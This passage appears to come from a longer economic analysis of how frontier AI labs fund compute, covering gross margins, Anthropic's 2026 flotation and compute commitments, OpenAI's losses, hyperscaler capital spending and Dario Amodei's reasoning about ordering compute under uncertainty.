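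Sevilla and colleagues tested the claim on GPT-5. They couldn't separate one model's sales from the others, so they counted everything OpenAI sold while GPT-5 was its main model, from August to December 2025. Revenue was about $6 billion and running the models cost $4 billion, leaving a gross profit of $2 billion, or a margin of about 30%. Staff, marketing and administration used up nearly all of that profit. In the four months before the launch, OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development. Dividing gross profit by that spending gives a k of only about 0.4, even before subtracting the other costs.

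Including GPT-5's successor, GPT-5.2, raises gross profit to about $4 billion by early 2026, but it also raises development costs to more than $7 billion. The starting date is debatable, because GPT-5 built on earlier research and some of the $5 billion helped with later models. GPT-5's main problem was its short life, as Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. The low margin also mattered, because at 85% the same $6 billion of sales would have left $5.1 billion, just enough to cover the research costs.

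Anthropic's accounts for early 2026 support Amodei's claim much better. After serving costs, partner fees and marketing, the company had $10.7 billion left from its sales in the first half of the year. Its operating expenses for all purposes in the second half of 2025 were about $9.4 billion, so those sales covered whatever part of the expenses went into the models it sold next. Research from before July 2025 also contributed to those models, but Anthropic was spending far less then.

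### From a 50% margin to an 80% margin

Suppose a laboratory has $20 billion in revenue and no outside funding. The table shows what it can spend on research compute at three gross margins and two levels of other costs.

| Gross margin | Left after serving customers | Research compute if other costs are $6bn | Research compute if other costs are $8bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $10bn | $4bn | $2bn |
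| 65% | $13bn | $7bn | $5bn |
| 80% | $16bn | $10bn | $8bn |

Raising the margin from 50% to 80% gives the laboratory 1.6 times as much gross profit but 2.5 or 4 times as much research compute, because salaries and other costs stay the same. The effect is largest for a company that had almost no research budget. With $8 billion of other costs and a margin of 40%, this laboratory couldn't buy any research compute.

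In the loop model, a higher margin raises s. With a revenue elasticity of 0.5, a permanent 2.5-fold increase in s raises revenue to 58% above its old path in the first year and eventually to 2.5 times that path.

Anthropic's gross profit rose about a hundredfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, from $0.14 billion to $13.9 billion. Revenue grew by a factor of 14 and gross margin by a factor of 7. The margin can't grow sevenfold again, since even a 100% margin would have added only another 17% to gross profit. Extrapolating the hundredfold rise would therefore soon require a gross margin above 100%.

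### How prices and scarce chips move the margin

If c is the cost of serving a task and p is its price, the gross margin is m = 1 − c/p. A 25% price cut with no change in costs lowers an 80% margin to 73% and a 50% margin to 33%. A laboratory with a low margin therefore has much less room to cut prices in a price war.

Anthropic has cut prices and serving costs together. Tom's Hardware reports the company's claim that a lower price and better efficiency make tasks about 40% cheaper for customers on Claude Opus 5.5 than on Opus 5, with no loss of margin. If the gross margin stays at 85%, a 40% price cut also reduces the gross profit on each task by 40%, so a laboratory has to sell 67% more tasks to earn the same gross profit. Sacra reports Anthropic's estimate that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026.

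New chips can raise margins by lowering the cost of producing tokens. 22V Research (2026), which advises investors, expects token prices to keep falling but thinks Anthropic's margins could still grow, because Nvidia's next generation of chips produces far more tokens per watt. For example, if the cost of producing a token halves while its price falls by 30%, a margin of 50% rises to 64%.

A shortage of chips can raise or lower the margin. Anthropic says that customers want more compute than it has, which would give it little reason to cut prices or leave chips idle. Tom's Hardware suspects that the shortage also held down serving costs in the first half of 2026. But when long-term capacity ran out, Anthropic had to rent chips at short notice, which is more expensive. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that Anthropic secured $5 billion of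 this short-notice compute in the third quarter, about half of the quarter's bill, and expects to use more of it.

Revenue per compute dollar fell by 36 cents that quarter, and the price cuts account for only about 6 cents. If the higher price of short-term chips explains all the rest, those chips cost about 40% more than the compute Anthropic used in the second quarter. The premium may be lower, because giving more compute to research would also have reduced revenue per compute dollar.

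Higher chip prices reduce research compute by more than the change in gross margin suggests. Suppose the average price of compute rises by 25% at a laboratory with a gross margin m of 0.85 and an s of 0.46. Then m falls only to about 0.81, and s to about 0.42. But each dollar of the research budget now buys 20% less compute, so the same revenue pays for roughly 27% less research compute.

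## Raising money for compute on expected future profits

When sales don't cover its research budget, a laboratory can raise money by selling claims on future profits. Shareholders, lenders, cloud companies and chip makers buy these claims, and their money is the F in the budget identity. How much they will pay depends mostly on how much they expect AI to earn.

### From a valuation to a compute budget

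Suppose investors value a laboratory at v times its yearly revenue, R, and each year it sells new shares that make up a fraction d of the whole firm. The sale brings in

F = d × v × R

A laboratory with annual revenue of $10 billion is worth $200 billion if v is 20. It can raise $10 billion by selling new shares that make up 5% of the firm. That equals a year's revenue, and the laboratory doesn't have to serve customers to get it.

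Anthropic's first sale of shares to the public is a very large example. Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 a share on 18 November, and The Paypers (2026) reports that the sale raised $81.3 billion. That total includes money from shares that the seven founders sold for themselves, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). It also leaves out two larger amounts of new money.

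| Part of the sale | Shares | Value at $83 | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shares | 956m | $79.4bn | Anthropic |
| Founders' shares | 24m | $2.0bn | The founders |
| Underwriters' option | 147m | $12.2bn | Anthropic |
| Private placement with business partners | 313m | $26.0bn | Anthropic |
| **New money for Anthropic** | **1,417m** | **$117.6bn** | |

The underwriters, the banks that ran the sale, used their full option to buy extra shares, as Anthropic (2026) announced at the closing. Libnanews' *Anthropic expects 104.8 billion net of two operations* reports from the final prospectus that about $117 billion would be left after fees. About $4.3 billion of that will go to tax on employees' shares. Google's $10 billion part of the private placement comes out of a commitment it had already made, so adding it to a model that already includes that commitment would count the money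 twice.

The offer price valued Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion. (Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) gives $1.41 trillion for the top of the earlier price range, with all shares counted.) Third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion is a pace of $67.8 billion a year, so v was about 22.1, and the new shares made up 7.8% of the firm:

0.078 × 22.1 × $67.8 billion ≈ $117 billion

The sale therefore raised about $1.73 for each dollar of annual revenue. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's own business left 46 cents of each dollar of revenue for research compute. The new money would pay the company's entire compute bill for three years at the third-quarter rate.

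The value of v depends on which revenue figure the modeller uses. It is 43 using the $35 billion that Anthropic booked in the twelve months to September, and 19 using the October run rate of $81 billion, which NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026) takes from the company's filing. Either value works if R uses the same revenue measure, but combining v from one measure with R from the other would make F wrong by more than a factor of two.

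A laboratory can also change d at short notice. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before pricing, proposed selling 801 million new shares at $70 to $78, or $59 billion at the midpoint. Including the underwriters' option, Anthropic sold 1,103 million new shares to the public for $92 billion. The offering's contribution to F rose by more than half in three days, with no change in revenue.

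Existing shareholders limit d because every sale of new shares shrinks their part of the firm. Anthropic sold about 14% of itself in 2026, including the shares sold in a May funding round. If it did that every year, an initial shareholder's stake would shrink to 22% of its original size after ten years.

### When the multiple stays the same, and when it moves

If v and d are constant, F is proportional to revenue. Research compute is then (s + d × v) × R, which is the revenue-financed rule with a larger share in place of s. As in the loop model, the larger share raises revenue but not its steady growth rate. Outside money can grow faster than revenue only while v or d is rising. Selling equity also gives little protection against a bad year. If revenue falls by a fifth, selling the same share of the firm raises a fifth less, so the laboratory has less to spend unless it has saved money from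 earlier equity sales.

Anthropic's multiple was fairly steady during 2026. In its May round, the company raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Its run rate that month was $47 billion, according to another Fortune article (2026). That makes v about 21, compared with 19 on the October run rate.

The ratio of Anthropic's valuation to its revenue has fallen over a longer period. *Finance and AI Timelines*, an essay from the spring of 2025, gives the company's valuation at the time as $61.5 billion, about 41 times its annualised revenue for the first quarter of 2025. By the flotation, revenue had risen 45-fold and the valuation 24-fold. Based on these two points alone, a 1% rise in revenue went with a rise of about 0.84% in the valuation.

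Expected growth largely explains why investors pay such multiples. As a simple example, suppose they expect revenue to grow by a factor G over five years. By then they expect the firm to keep a quarter of its revenue as profit and to sell for 20 times that profit, or 5 times revenue. If they require a return of 15% a year and the firm sells no more shares in the meantime, then

v = 5G/1.15⁵ ≈ 2.5G

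A multiple of 22 requires revenue to grow about ninefold, or 55% a year, to roughly $600 billion. If investors lower their forecast to 30% a year while current revenue stays the same, the multiple v falls to about 9, and selling 7.8% of the firm raises $49 billion instead of $117 billion.

The Paypers reports that in early October, weeks before Anthropic's flotation, prospective buyers thought a valuation of up to $2 trillion was fair. They came down to $1.4 trillion or $1.5 trillion after a company briefing on its finances, and some considered $1.1 trillion after technology shares fell in early November. A 7.8% stake is worth $156 billion at the highest of these valuations and $86 billion at the lowest. Anthropic's run rate rose from $71 billion to $81 billion during October, so the multiple of revenue that buyers were willing to pay fell while revenue was rising.

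Some demand for Anthropic's shares doesn't reflect a forecast of profits. Index funds have to buy what is in their index, and the research firm Intropic expects that by the end of the year they and similar funds will buy up to 30% of the shares offered, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The share price affects the compute budget only when the company sells shares. Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, but the company received no cash from that rise.

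### Lenders, parent companies and suppliers

Lenders get back only their loan plus interest, even if the firm becomes ten times more valuable, so they care much more about how likely it is to fail than about how much it might grow. According to thezvi, Anthropic's credit rating is BB+, one notch below investment grade, and its junior debt yields about 8.5%. Amodei told CNBC that he hopes for an investment-grade rating and would like to borrow at some point.

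*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* represents these limits with a cost of capital and a cap on leverage, meaning borrowing relative to the firm's own resources. Suppose lenders will provide three times a laboratory's yearly cash flow. thezvi gives Anthropic's cash flow in the first half of 2026 as $3.9 billion, which is $7.8 billion a year at the same rate, so it could borrow about $23 billion. A laboratory with negative cash flow couldn't borrow at all, even if it expected large future profits. Under such a rule, debt depends more on present earnings than equity does.

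A laboratory can get past such a cap if another company guarantees the debt. Cape Fear Advisors describes a separate company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip maker Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Anthropic's rent counts as compute spending, but the $35 billion is not included in its F.

Anthropic has also raised money from Amazon and Google through convertible notes, which are loans that later turn into shares. When the company's valuation rises, the notes become more valuable, and Anthropic must record the increase as a loss under accounting rules. Hindustan Times reports $34.3 billion of such charges in 2025 and $72.4 billion in the first half of 2026, mostly from these notes. Compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in that half-year, although Business Today attributes the period's loss of about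 $80 billion largely to the cost of computing. A modeller who read the net loss as money spent would greatly overestimate how much finance Anthropic needed.

An AI team inside a larger company doesn't have to sell shares or borrow to fund its compute, because the parent can pay for it from other business, as Google can from advertising. The parent's shareholders still bear the cost, but they can't easily refuse money for one project, whereas investors in a separate laboratory can. The team's spending is limited by the parent's profit and borrowing power.

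Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares in a private placement to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which all supply chips, memory or computing power to the AI industry. A supplier can pay a higher price for shares than other investors because some of the money comes back to it as sales. Suppose a chip maker with a 70% gross margin invests $10 billion in a laboratory, which spends it all on the firm's chips. The chips cost $3 billion to make, so the chip maker has paid $3 billion for $10 billion of shares. But if it could have sold the same chips to someone else for cash, it has given up the full $10 billion. The supplier also takes on more risk, because it would lose both a customer and an investment if the laboratory failed.

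This circular financing is limited at Anthropic. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud. Google has promised to invest up to $40 billion, and Anthropic has agreed to spend about $114.5 billion on Google's cloud. Amazon and Google could therefore fund at most about a third of this spending, and the rest has to come from customers or other investors.

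### Working backwards from the cloud companies' spending

In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer companies' expectations for AI from their investment. They take the spending of five technology companies as given and calculate how much more productive AI would have to be for that spending to pay off.

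The five are Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Their combined capital expenditure was $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025, with a forecast of $755 billion for 2026 and an estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027. The four-year total is $2,452 billion. The 2025 figure is below Newton's, partly because Wachter and Wachter use Microsoft's and Oracle's financial years.

In the model, the AI sector and the rest of the economy each produce output equal to z^(2/3) × K^(1/3), where K is capital and z is productivity. AI productivity occasionally jumps, which Wachter and Wachter call a boom. Each data centre then earns more, so firms keep building until the last one just covers its cost, a required return of 15% a year plus 25% for wear. The best amount of capital is proportional to z, so if firms multiply their capital by some factor, they must believe that productivity has risen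 by the same factor.

To find that factor, B, the model starts from 2022, when the companies spent $155 billion. If that replaced the quarter of their capital that wore out, they owned $620 billion. After the boom they replace the usual $155 billion, add 620 × (B − 1) to reach the new level, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years:

155 + 620(B − 1) + 3 × 155B = 2,452

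The solution is B ≈ 2.7. The required return cancels out, so the result doesn't depend on the 15%.

Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030.

| Further booms | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441bn |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186bn |
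| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192bn |

The first row matters most for a takeoff model. The companies are right that AI has become 2.7 times as productive, but their spending still settles 60% below the 2027 estimate because they have finished expanding and only replace what wears out. A trend rule fitted to the years 2024 to 2027 would not predict any of that fall.

For the years after 2030, the paper uses share prices. The S&P 500 index of large American companies pays dividends of about 1.06% of its price, and Wachter and Wachter put the required return at about 8%. Dividends would then have to grow by roughly 7% a year, which matches AI-sector growth if a boom has a 4% chance of arriving each year. As AI's share of the economy rises, growth in the whole economy approaches the same rate. This is the weakest step in the paper, because it credits AI with the growth of every company in the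 index and counts only dividends, although American companies also return a lot of cash by buying back shares.

Wachter and Wachter do not model bankruptcy, though they open by warning that the five companies risk it unless their profits grow in line with their spending. That risk is a reason to take the spending seriously as evidence of what managers believe. In the model, firms cannot default, lenders cannot refuse them, and capital is always available at the required return. If managers have overestimated the boom, Wachter and Wachter expect falling share prices, missed interest payments, perhaps bankruptcy, and then less investment, but they describe this only in words.

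The estimate of 2.7 is also uncertain, because three quarters of the $2,452 billion was still a forecast and none of the companies had given formal guidance for 2027. If spending in 2027 only matched 2026, B would be about 2.4. Companies in a race may each build for a market that only one of them can win, in which case their combined spending would be higher than any consistent set of beliefs could justify. But Wachter and Wachter note that cautious managers could also be spending too little. When they treat each company separately, B ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, which set up a $50 billion financing programme in February 2026 to pay for its next year of building.

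Using the result in a model of laboratories raises another problem, because the estimate for Amazon in 2027 relies partly on computing capacity promised to OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon's spending therefore depends partly on whether investors keep funding those two companies, so it isn't independent evidence that AI will be worth the money.

Outside money could also become more expensive if AI succeeds. Wachter and Wachter find that, with moderate risk aversion, investors would demand a return about 3 percentage points higher on shares once AI made up nearly the whole economy. In the five-year valuation example, raising the required return from 15% to 18% lowers v by about 12%.

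### Do share prices imply modest AI?

*Finance and AI Timelines* argues from spring 2025 prices that investors expected AI to be valuable but no more transformative than the search engine. OpenAI was then worth $260 billion, Anthropic $61.5 billion, and Safe Superintelligence, which promised to sell nothing before it built superintelligence, $32 billion. If the three had similar chances of building a technology worth tens of trillions of dollars, their valuations should have been similar. The essay attributes the gap to OpenAI having the best chance of becoming another Google or Facebook. If the prize were $50 trillion, a $32 billion valuation would imply only about a 0.06% chance of winning it, before any discount for time or risk.

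The essay predicts that investors would lose patience in the next recession or bear market. Labs would then have to build products that earn money, such as customer-service agents, and would put less into automating AI research, which the essay describes as unprofitable. Progress would be much slower if the money for data centres had to come from sales.

One reply to the essay doubts that investors could force such a change on OpenAI, because Sam Altman had already defeated the board's attempt to remove him. It adds that the main way to improve profits would be to cut research, which is hard for a company that plans to own its data centres. Another commenter points to Google, whose Gemini 2.5 model was at or near the frontier at the time. If investors abandoned the independent laboratories, frontier research could continue inside profitable technology companies or with government money.

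Later events favour the critics on funding. Anthropic was worth 24 times as much by November 2026, and the five companies' planned capital expenditure for that year was well above the half trillion dollars in the scenario *AI 2027* that the essay had questioned. The essay also expected earning money to conflict with automating research, but that hasn't really happened. Claude Code, a tool for writing software, drove much of Anthropic's growth, and laboratories use the same kind of tool in their own research.

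The essay's argument has a more basic weakness, which is that a share price measures only the profit shareholders expect to keep. That profit can be small even if AI transforms the economy, because competition may pass most of the gains to customers and governments may tax the rest. *GATE*'s planner counts all of those gains, including the ones investors ignore because they won't receive them. Prices also carry little information about outcomes in which money stops mattering. For example, thezvi remarks that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

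### OpenAI's losses and Anthropic's cash

Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* reports third-quarter 2026 results that show how differently the two leading labs depend on outside money.

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10bn | $17bn |
| Operating loss | $10.9bn | $0.57bn |
| Loss over a year at this rate | $43.6bn | $2.3bn |
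| Valuation | $1.25tn (target) | $1.5tn (offer price) |
| Share of the firm to sell each year to cover the loss | 3.5% | 0.15% |

The gap is probably wider than the table shows. OpenAI's loss is calculated from an "adjusted" margin of −109%, and adjusted margins usually exclude the cost of shares given to staff, which Anthropic's loss includes. thezvi cites an adjusted margin of 11% for Anthropic in the same quarter.

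OpenAI's revenue grew by roughly 50% from the second quarter to the third while its loss grew by only 8%, so sales covered a larger share of its costs, though still less than half. Investors have to provide the rest, and they seem to have become more demanding. In September, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. By November, according to The Paypers, the valuation it sought was roughly a tenth lower, at $1.25 trillion before the new money. At the third-quarter rate of loss, $30 billion would last about eight months.

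Anthropic depended on investors in much the same way until recently, with operating losses of $2.98 billion in 2024 and $8.06 billion in 2025. Then its revenue overtook its costs, and its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive. Most of the $141.1 billion it had raised was still unspent at the end of June. In the budget identity, F was zero or slightly negative for that half-year, leaving aside any equipment purchases, even though Anthropic had just completed a $65 billion funding round. Part of the cash flow was a return on investors' money, since Anthropic earned more than $1 billion of interest on its cash in those six months (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*).

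Even if its valuation halved, OpenAI could cover the same loss by selling 7% of itself a year. The danger is that investors stop buying its shares altogether, in which case it would have to halve its costs or double its revenue once its cash ran out. Anthropic would be affected later, because its reserves at the end of June and the money from its flotation add up to about $249 billion, enough for more than six years of compute at its third-quarter rate of spending. But Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases falls due in the year to September 2027, nearly twice that rate.

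## Compute contracts signed before the revenue exists

Anthropic signed most of those compute contracts long before it would have the revenue to pay for them. Even a lab that covers all its costs from sales has to do this, because it orders compute well before it can use it.

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026. The company spent $5.56 billion on compute that quarter. If it ordered all of that on its usual schedule, 12 to 18 months ahead, it placed the orders between October 2024 and June 2025. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2025 was $0.37 billion, so it was committing to quarterly spending of about 15 times its revenue. The profitable quarter therefore depended on orders that Anthropic's revenue could not have covered when it placed them.

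### How long capacity takes to build

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long a laboratory has to wait for compute at different levels of investment:

| What the laboratory needs | Investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30m | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30m to $1bn | 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3bn | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10bn to $30bn | 2 to 3 years |
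| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30bn | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300bn | 4 to 5 years |

Build times vary a lot between projects. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion site will probably take four to five years. As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI adds a year of waiting for each tenfold increase in compute, although a later passage in the same analysis gives the figure as eight months.

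Epoch AI expected these delays to slow the growth of compute soon. Investors would rather pay for a tenfold increase and see what it earns before deciding on the next one than pay for a thousandfold increase at once. They also wait longer for that evidence as projects get larger. At its growth rate of 2.2x a year, OpenAI's stock of compute would have been worth a trillion dollars around 2030. Epoch AI moved that date to around 2035 to account for longer lead times. It acknowledged that better benchmarks might let investors judge returns before a model is on sale, and that companies might find ways to build faster.

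The slowdown hasn't appeared yet. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, and Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill was 4.8 times what it was a year earlier. One reason may be that a laboratory can rent capacity that another company has already started building. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026), Anthropic signed a series of contracts with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, between May and October 2026 and expected to have the full capacity by December. But somebody had to order those chips earlier, so renting them shifts the risk of ordering early to another company.

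### How much to order

Suppose a laboratory with $50 billion of revenue is ordering compute for a later year. There is a 25% chance that its customers will want to spend $100 billion that year, a 50% chance that they will want to spend $200 billion, and a 25% chance that they will want to spend $400 billion.

Each dollar of compute supports up to $2 of sales, including the research needed to keep the models competitive. Other costs are $40 billion, and the laboratory has to pay for the whole order even if it doesn't use it. Its profit is then

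the lesser of demand and 2 × order − order − $40 billion

| Order | Profit if demand is $100bn | If $200bn | If $400bn | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50bn | $10bn | $10bn | $10bn | $10bn |
| $100bn | −$40bn | $60bn | $60bn | $35bn |
| $200bn | −$140bn | −$40bn | $160bn | −$15bn |

With the smallest order, the laboratory never loses money, but it turns away $100 billion of sales if demand quadruples and $300 billion if demand grows eightfold. Some of the customers it turns away may never come back. With the largest order, the laboratory loses money unless demand grows eightfold.

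Another dollar of compute brings in $2 if there are customers for it and nothing otherwise, so it is worth buying when the chance of selling it is above 50%. Demand has a 75% chance of reaching $200 billion but only a 25% chance of going higher. The best order is therefore $100 billion of compute, which is enough to serve $200 billion of demand.

That answer assumes the laboratory can survive a loss of $40 billion. If it has only $10 billion in reserve and nobody will lend to it, it goes bankrupt whenever demand merely doubles. The largest order it can survive is

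revenue in the bad case − other costs + reserves

or $100 billion − $40 billion + $10 billion = $70 billion. Ordering $70 billion instead of $100 billion lowers the average profit from $35 billion to $20 billion. The laboratory gives up $15 billion on average to avoid a 25% chance of bankruptcy, which is worthwhile if bankruptcy would destroy more than $60 billion of value. At 20 times revenue, this laboratory is worth $1 trillion.

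With $40 billion in reserve, the laboratory could safely order the full $100 billion of compute. In three cases out of four, it would never need to spend the reserve. Outside finance can therefore increase a laboratory's compute even if the money is never spent.

### Amodei on buying compute

Dario Amodei has explained Anthropic's orders in much the same way. At a conference in December 2025, reported in Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*, he described a "cone of uncertainty" around future revenue. He didn't know whether revenue would reach $20 billion or $50 billion the following year, but he already had to decide how much compute to buy for 2027. He wanted to buy an amount Anthropic could afford "even in the 10th percentile scenario", where nine out of ten possible outcomes are better. He added that the company's margins determine how large an error it can absorb.

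A company that follows this rule will usually have too little compute. That fits Anthropic's experience in 2026, when it paid extra for capacity at short notice.

Amodei gave a more detailed account on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of the year and had been growing tenfold a year, so it could in theory reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. He said that if he ordered $1 trillion of compute a year on that basis and revenue came to only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would be $250 billion by then, a quarter of the compute bill.

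The $800 billion case is dangerous because the compute order uses up all the expected revenue. The hypothetical lab's best order is only half the revenue it expects in the middle case. If Amodei had ordered $500 billion of compute, revenue of $800 billion would have left $300 billion for other costs, though the fivefold case would still have been ruinous.

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, thought this caution was hard to reconcile with Amodei's belief that AI might match a "country of geniuses" within one to three years. Patel said he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run such a system, since it could start its own companies or do AI research even if existing firms were slow to use it. Amodei replied that nobody could supply $10 trillion of compute starting in mid-2027, and that a laboratory could be right about the technology and still go bankrupt if the technology arrived a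 year late. He also doubted that $1 trillion of compute a year would be much more useful than $300 billion, though Patel said it would be if a competitor was buying $1 trillion.

Amodei's argument is convincing for a single company with debts to pay. It doesn't account for Patel's point about competitors, because a lab that orders compute cautiously can also fail by falling behind.

In Amodei's simplified example of what happens once the compute arrives, a laboratory pays $100 billion a year for compute and plans to use half for research. The other half can support $150 billion of revenue. The table extends his example to higher and lower demand, ignoring staff and other costs.

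| Revenue | Compute for customers | Compute left for research | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90bn | $30bn | $70bn | −$10bn |
| $150bn | $50bn | $50bn | $50bn |
| $210bn | $70bn | $30bn | $110bn |

Until new capacity arrives, a laboratory's total compute is fixed, so higher sales leave less of it for research. This reverses the usual revenue loop. Amodei says a laboratory in this position loses money if demand is lower than planned, but on his own numbers it would make a loss only if revenue fell by more than a third, to below $100 billion.

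In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), an interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang, Amodei said Anthropic had planned for compute to grow tenfold a year. But he also said it might have three or four times as much compute a year later, so the tenfold figure probably refers to demand. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue was about 12 times that of a year earlier, while the compute bill was less than five times as large. Amodei called raising money a buffer against the cone of uncertainty, the role reserves play in the invented laboratory.

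### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's amended prospectus of 10 November 2026 lists $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. The total covers contracts in force on 30 September and others that Anthropic signed afterwards. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the schedule:

| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
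|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7bn | $70.7bn |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9bn | $117bn |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $449bn | $30bn |

Tom's Hardware compiled the terms of the main contracts from the October prospectus. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the updated minimum for Google.

| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave? |
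|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google's chips) | $161.2bn | Five years per lease | Only after a default |
| Google | At least $121.3bn | To July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110bn | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | To May 2033 | Only after a serious breach, or for capacity that Microsoft doesn't deliver |
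| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5bn | Into 2029 | Yes, at 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6bn | Into 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda | About $41.3bn | Into 2034 | Partly; either side can end $34.9bn of it if Lambda doesn't secure a site in time |
| AMD | Probably over $20bn | From 2027 | Only if AMD seriously breaches the contract |

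The contracts in the first four rows add up to $437 billion, nearly half of the total, and Anthropic has almost no way to exit them. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains that if Anthropic spends less with Amazon than the minimum, it must pay the difference. For example, if it had bought $80 billion of services by April 2036, it would still owe $30 billion. But Sean notes that Anthropic pays the three cloud companies only as they deliver the capacity, so if they build late, its payments also come later.

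The SpaceXAI contract is much less risky. At full delivery it costs about $3.1 billion a month, so cancelling with three months' notice would cost about $9 billion. If the hypothetical laboratory could also cancel $30 billion of its $100 billion order at 90 days' notice, its loss in the bad case would fall from $40 billion to $17.5 billion, and it could place the full order with less than half the reserves.

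Understanding AI (2026) concludes that Anthropic needs hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue to recoup its commitments, and that it could struggle if demand for products such as Claude Code is close to its limit. At the third-quarter ratio of $1.72 of revenue per dollar of compute, $117 billion of compute a year would correspond to about $200 billion in annual revenue.

But Anthropic could probably survive for several years without that growth. If its revenue stayed at the October run rate of $81 billion and half of it was left after all costs except compute, it would have $172 billion by the end of 2030 to put towards $452 billion of commitments. Its existing reserves and the money from its flotation, about $249 billion, would cover most of the $280 billion gap. If the commitments include the SpaceXAI contract, ending that contract ten months early would cover the rest. Anthropic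 would still owe about $449 billion after 2030, and it would be in much more trouble if revenue fell.

Some of Anthropic's financing becomes more expensive if its sales fall short. Anthropic can pay part of its Broadcom leases by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). The notes normally carry 9% interest, but the rate rises to 13% if Anthropic fails to meet certain revenue conditions. Broadcom can then also convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price, so each dollar of debt converts into about $1.18 worth of shares.

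### Why earlier totals were lower

Earlier reports put Anthropic's commitments at anything from $518 billion to $807 billion. Most of the difference comes from which contracts each count includes.

| Count | Date in 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $518bn | September | Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, SpaceXAI and AMD |
| Over $600bn | October | The same six, plus about $86bn with Nscale and Lambda |
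| $782bn to $807bn | Late October | Larger contracts with Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, plus $125bn to $150bn of Google chips for 2028 to 2031 |
| $895.4bn | 2 November | Anthropic's own total, including recent contracts |
| $900.9bn | 10 November | Anthropic's updated total |

The lowest figure for Anthropic's compute commitments, $518 billion, comes from Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, which drew on a confidential draft of the prospectus. About 80% of that sum could not be canceled or had to be paid regardless of use. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026) relays a figure of over $600 billion from a later draft, plus another $150 billion that might follow from negotiations. Anthropic left the total blank in the first public version, so journalists added up the contracts themselves. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's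 IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns that the $807 billion figure mixes firm commitments with spending that may never happen.

UA.News also cites a total of $542 billion to $567 billion and reports that Anthropic had agreed to $417 billion of it by the end of 2025. That date is probably wrong, because Tom's Hardware puts the company's minimum purchase commitments at that point at only about $55 billion, excluding leases.

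Reuters compares Anthropic's plans with Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion infrastructure project. OpenAI expects to share that cost with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX, whereas the $900.9 billion is Anthropic's own obligation. Their near-term spending is easier to compare. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which is 1.25 times its annualised revenue in the third quarter. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion over the following year, about 1.04 times its own annualised revenue.

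### Past revenue, expected revenue and valuations

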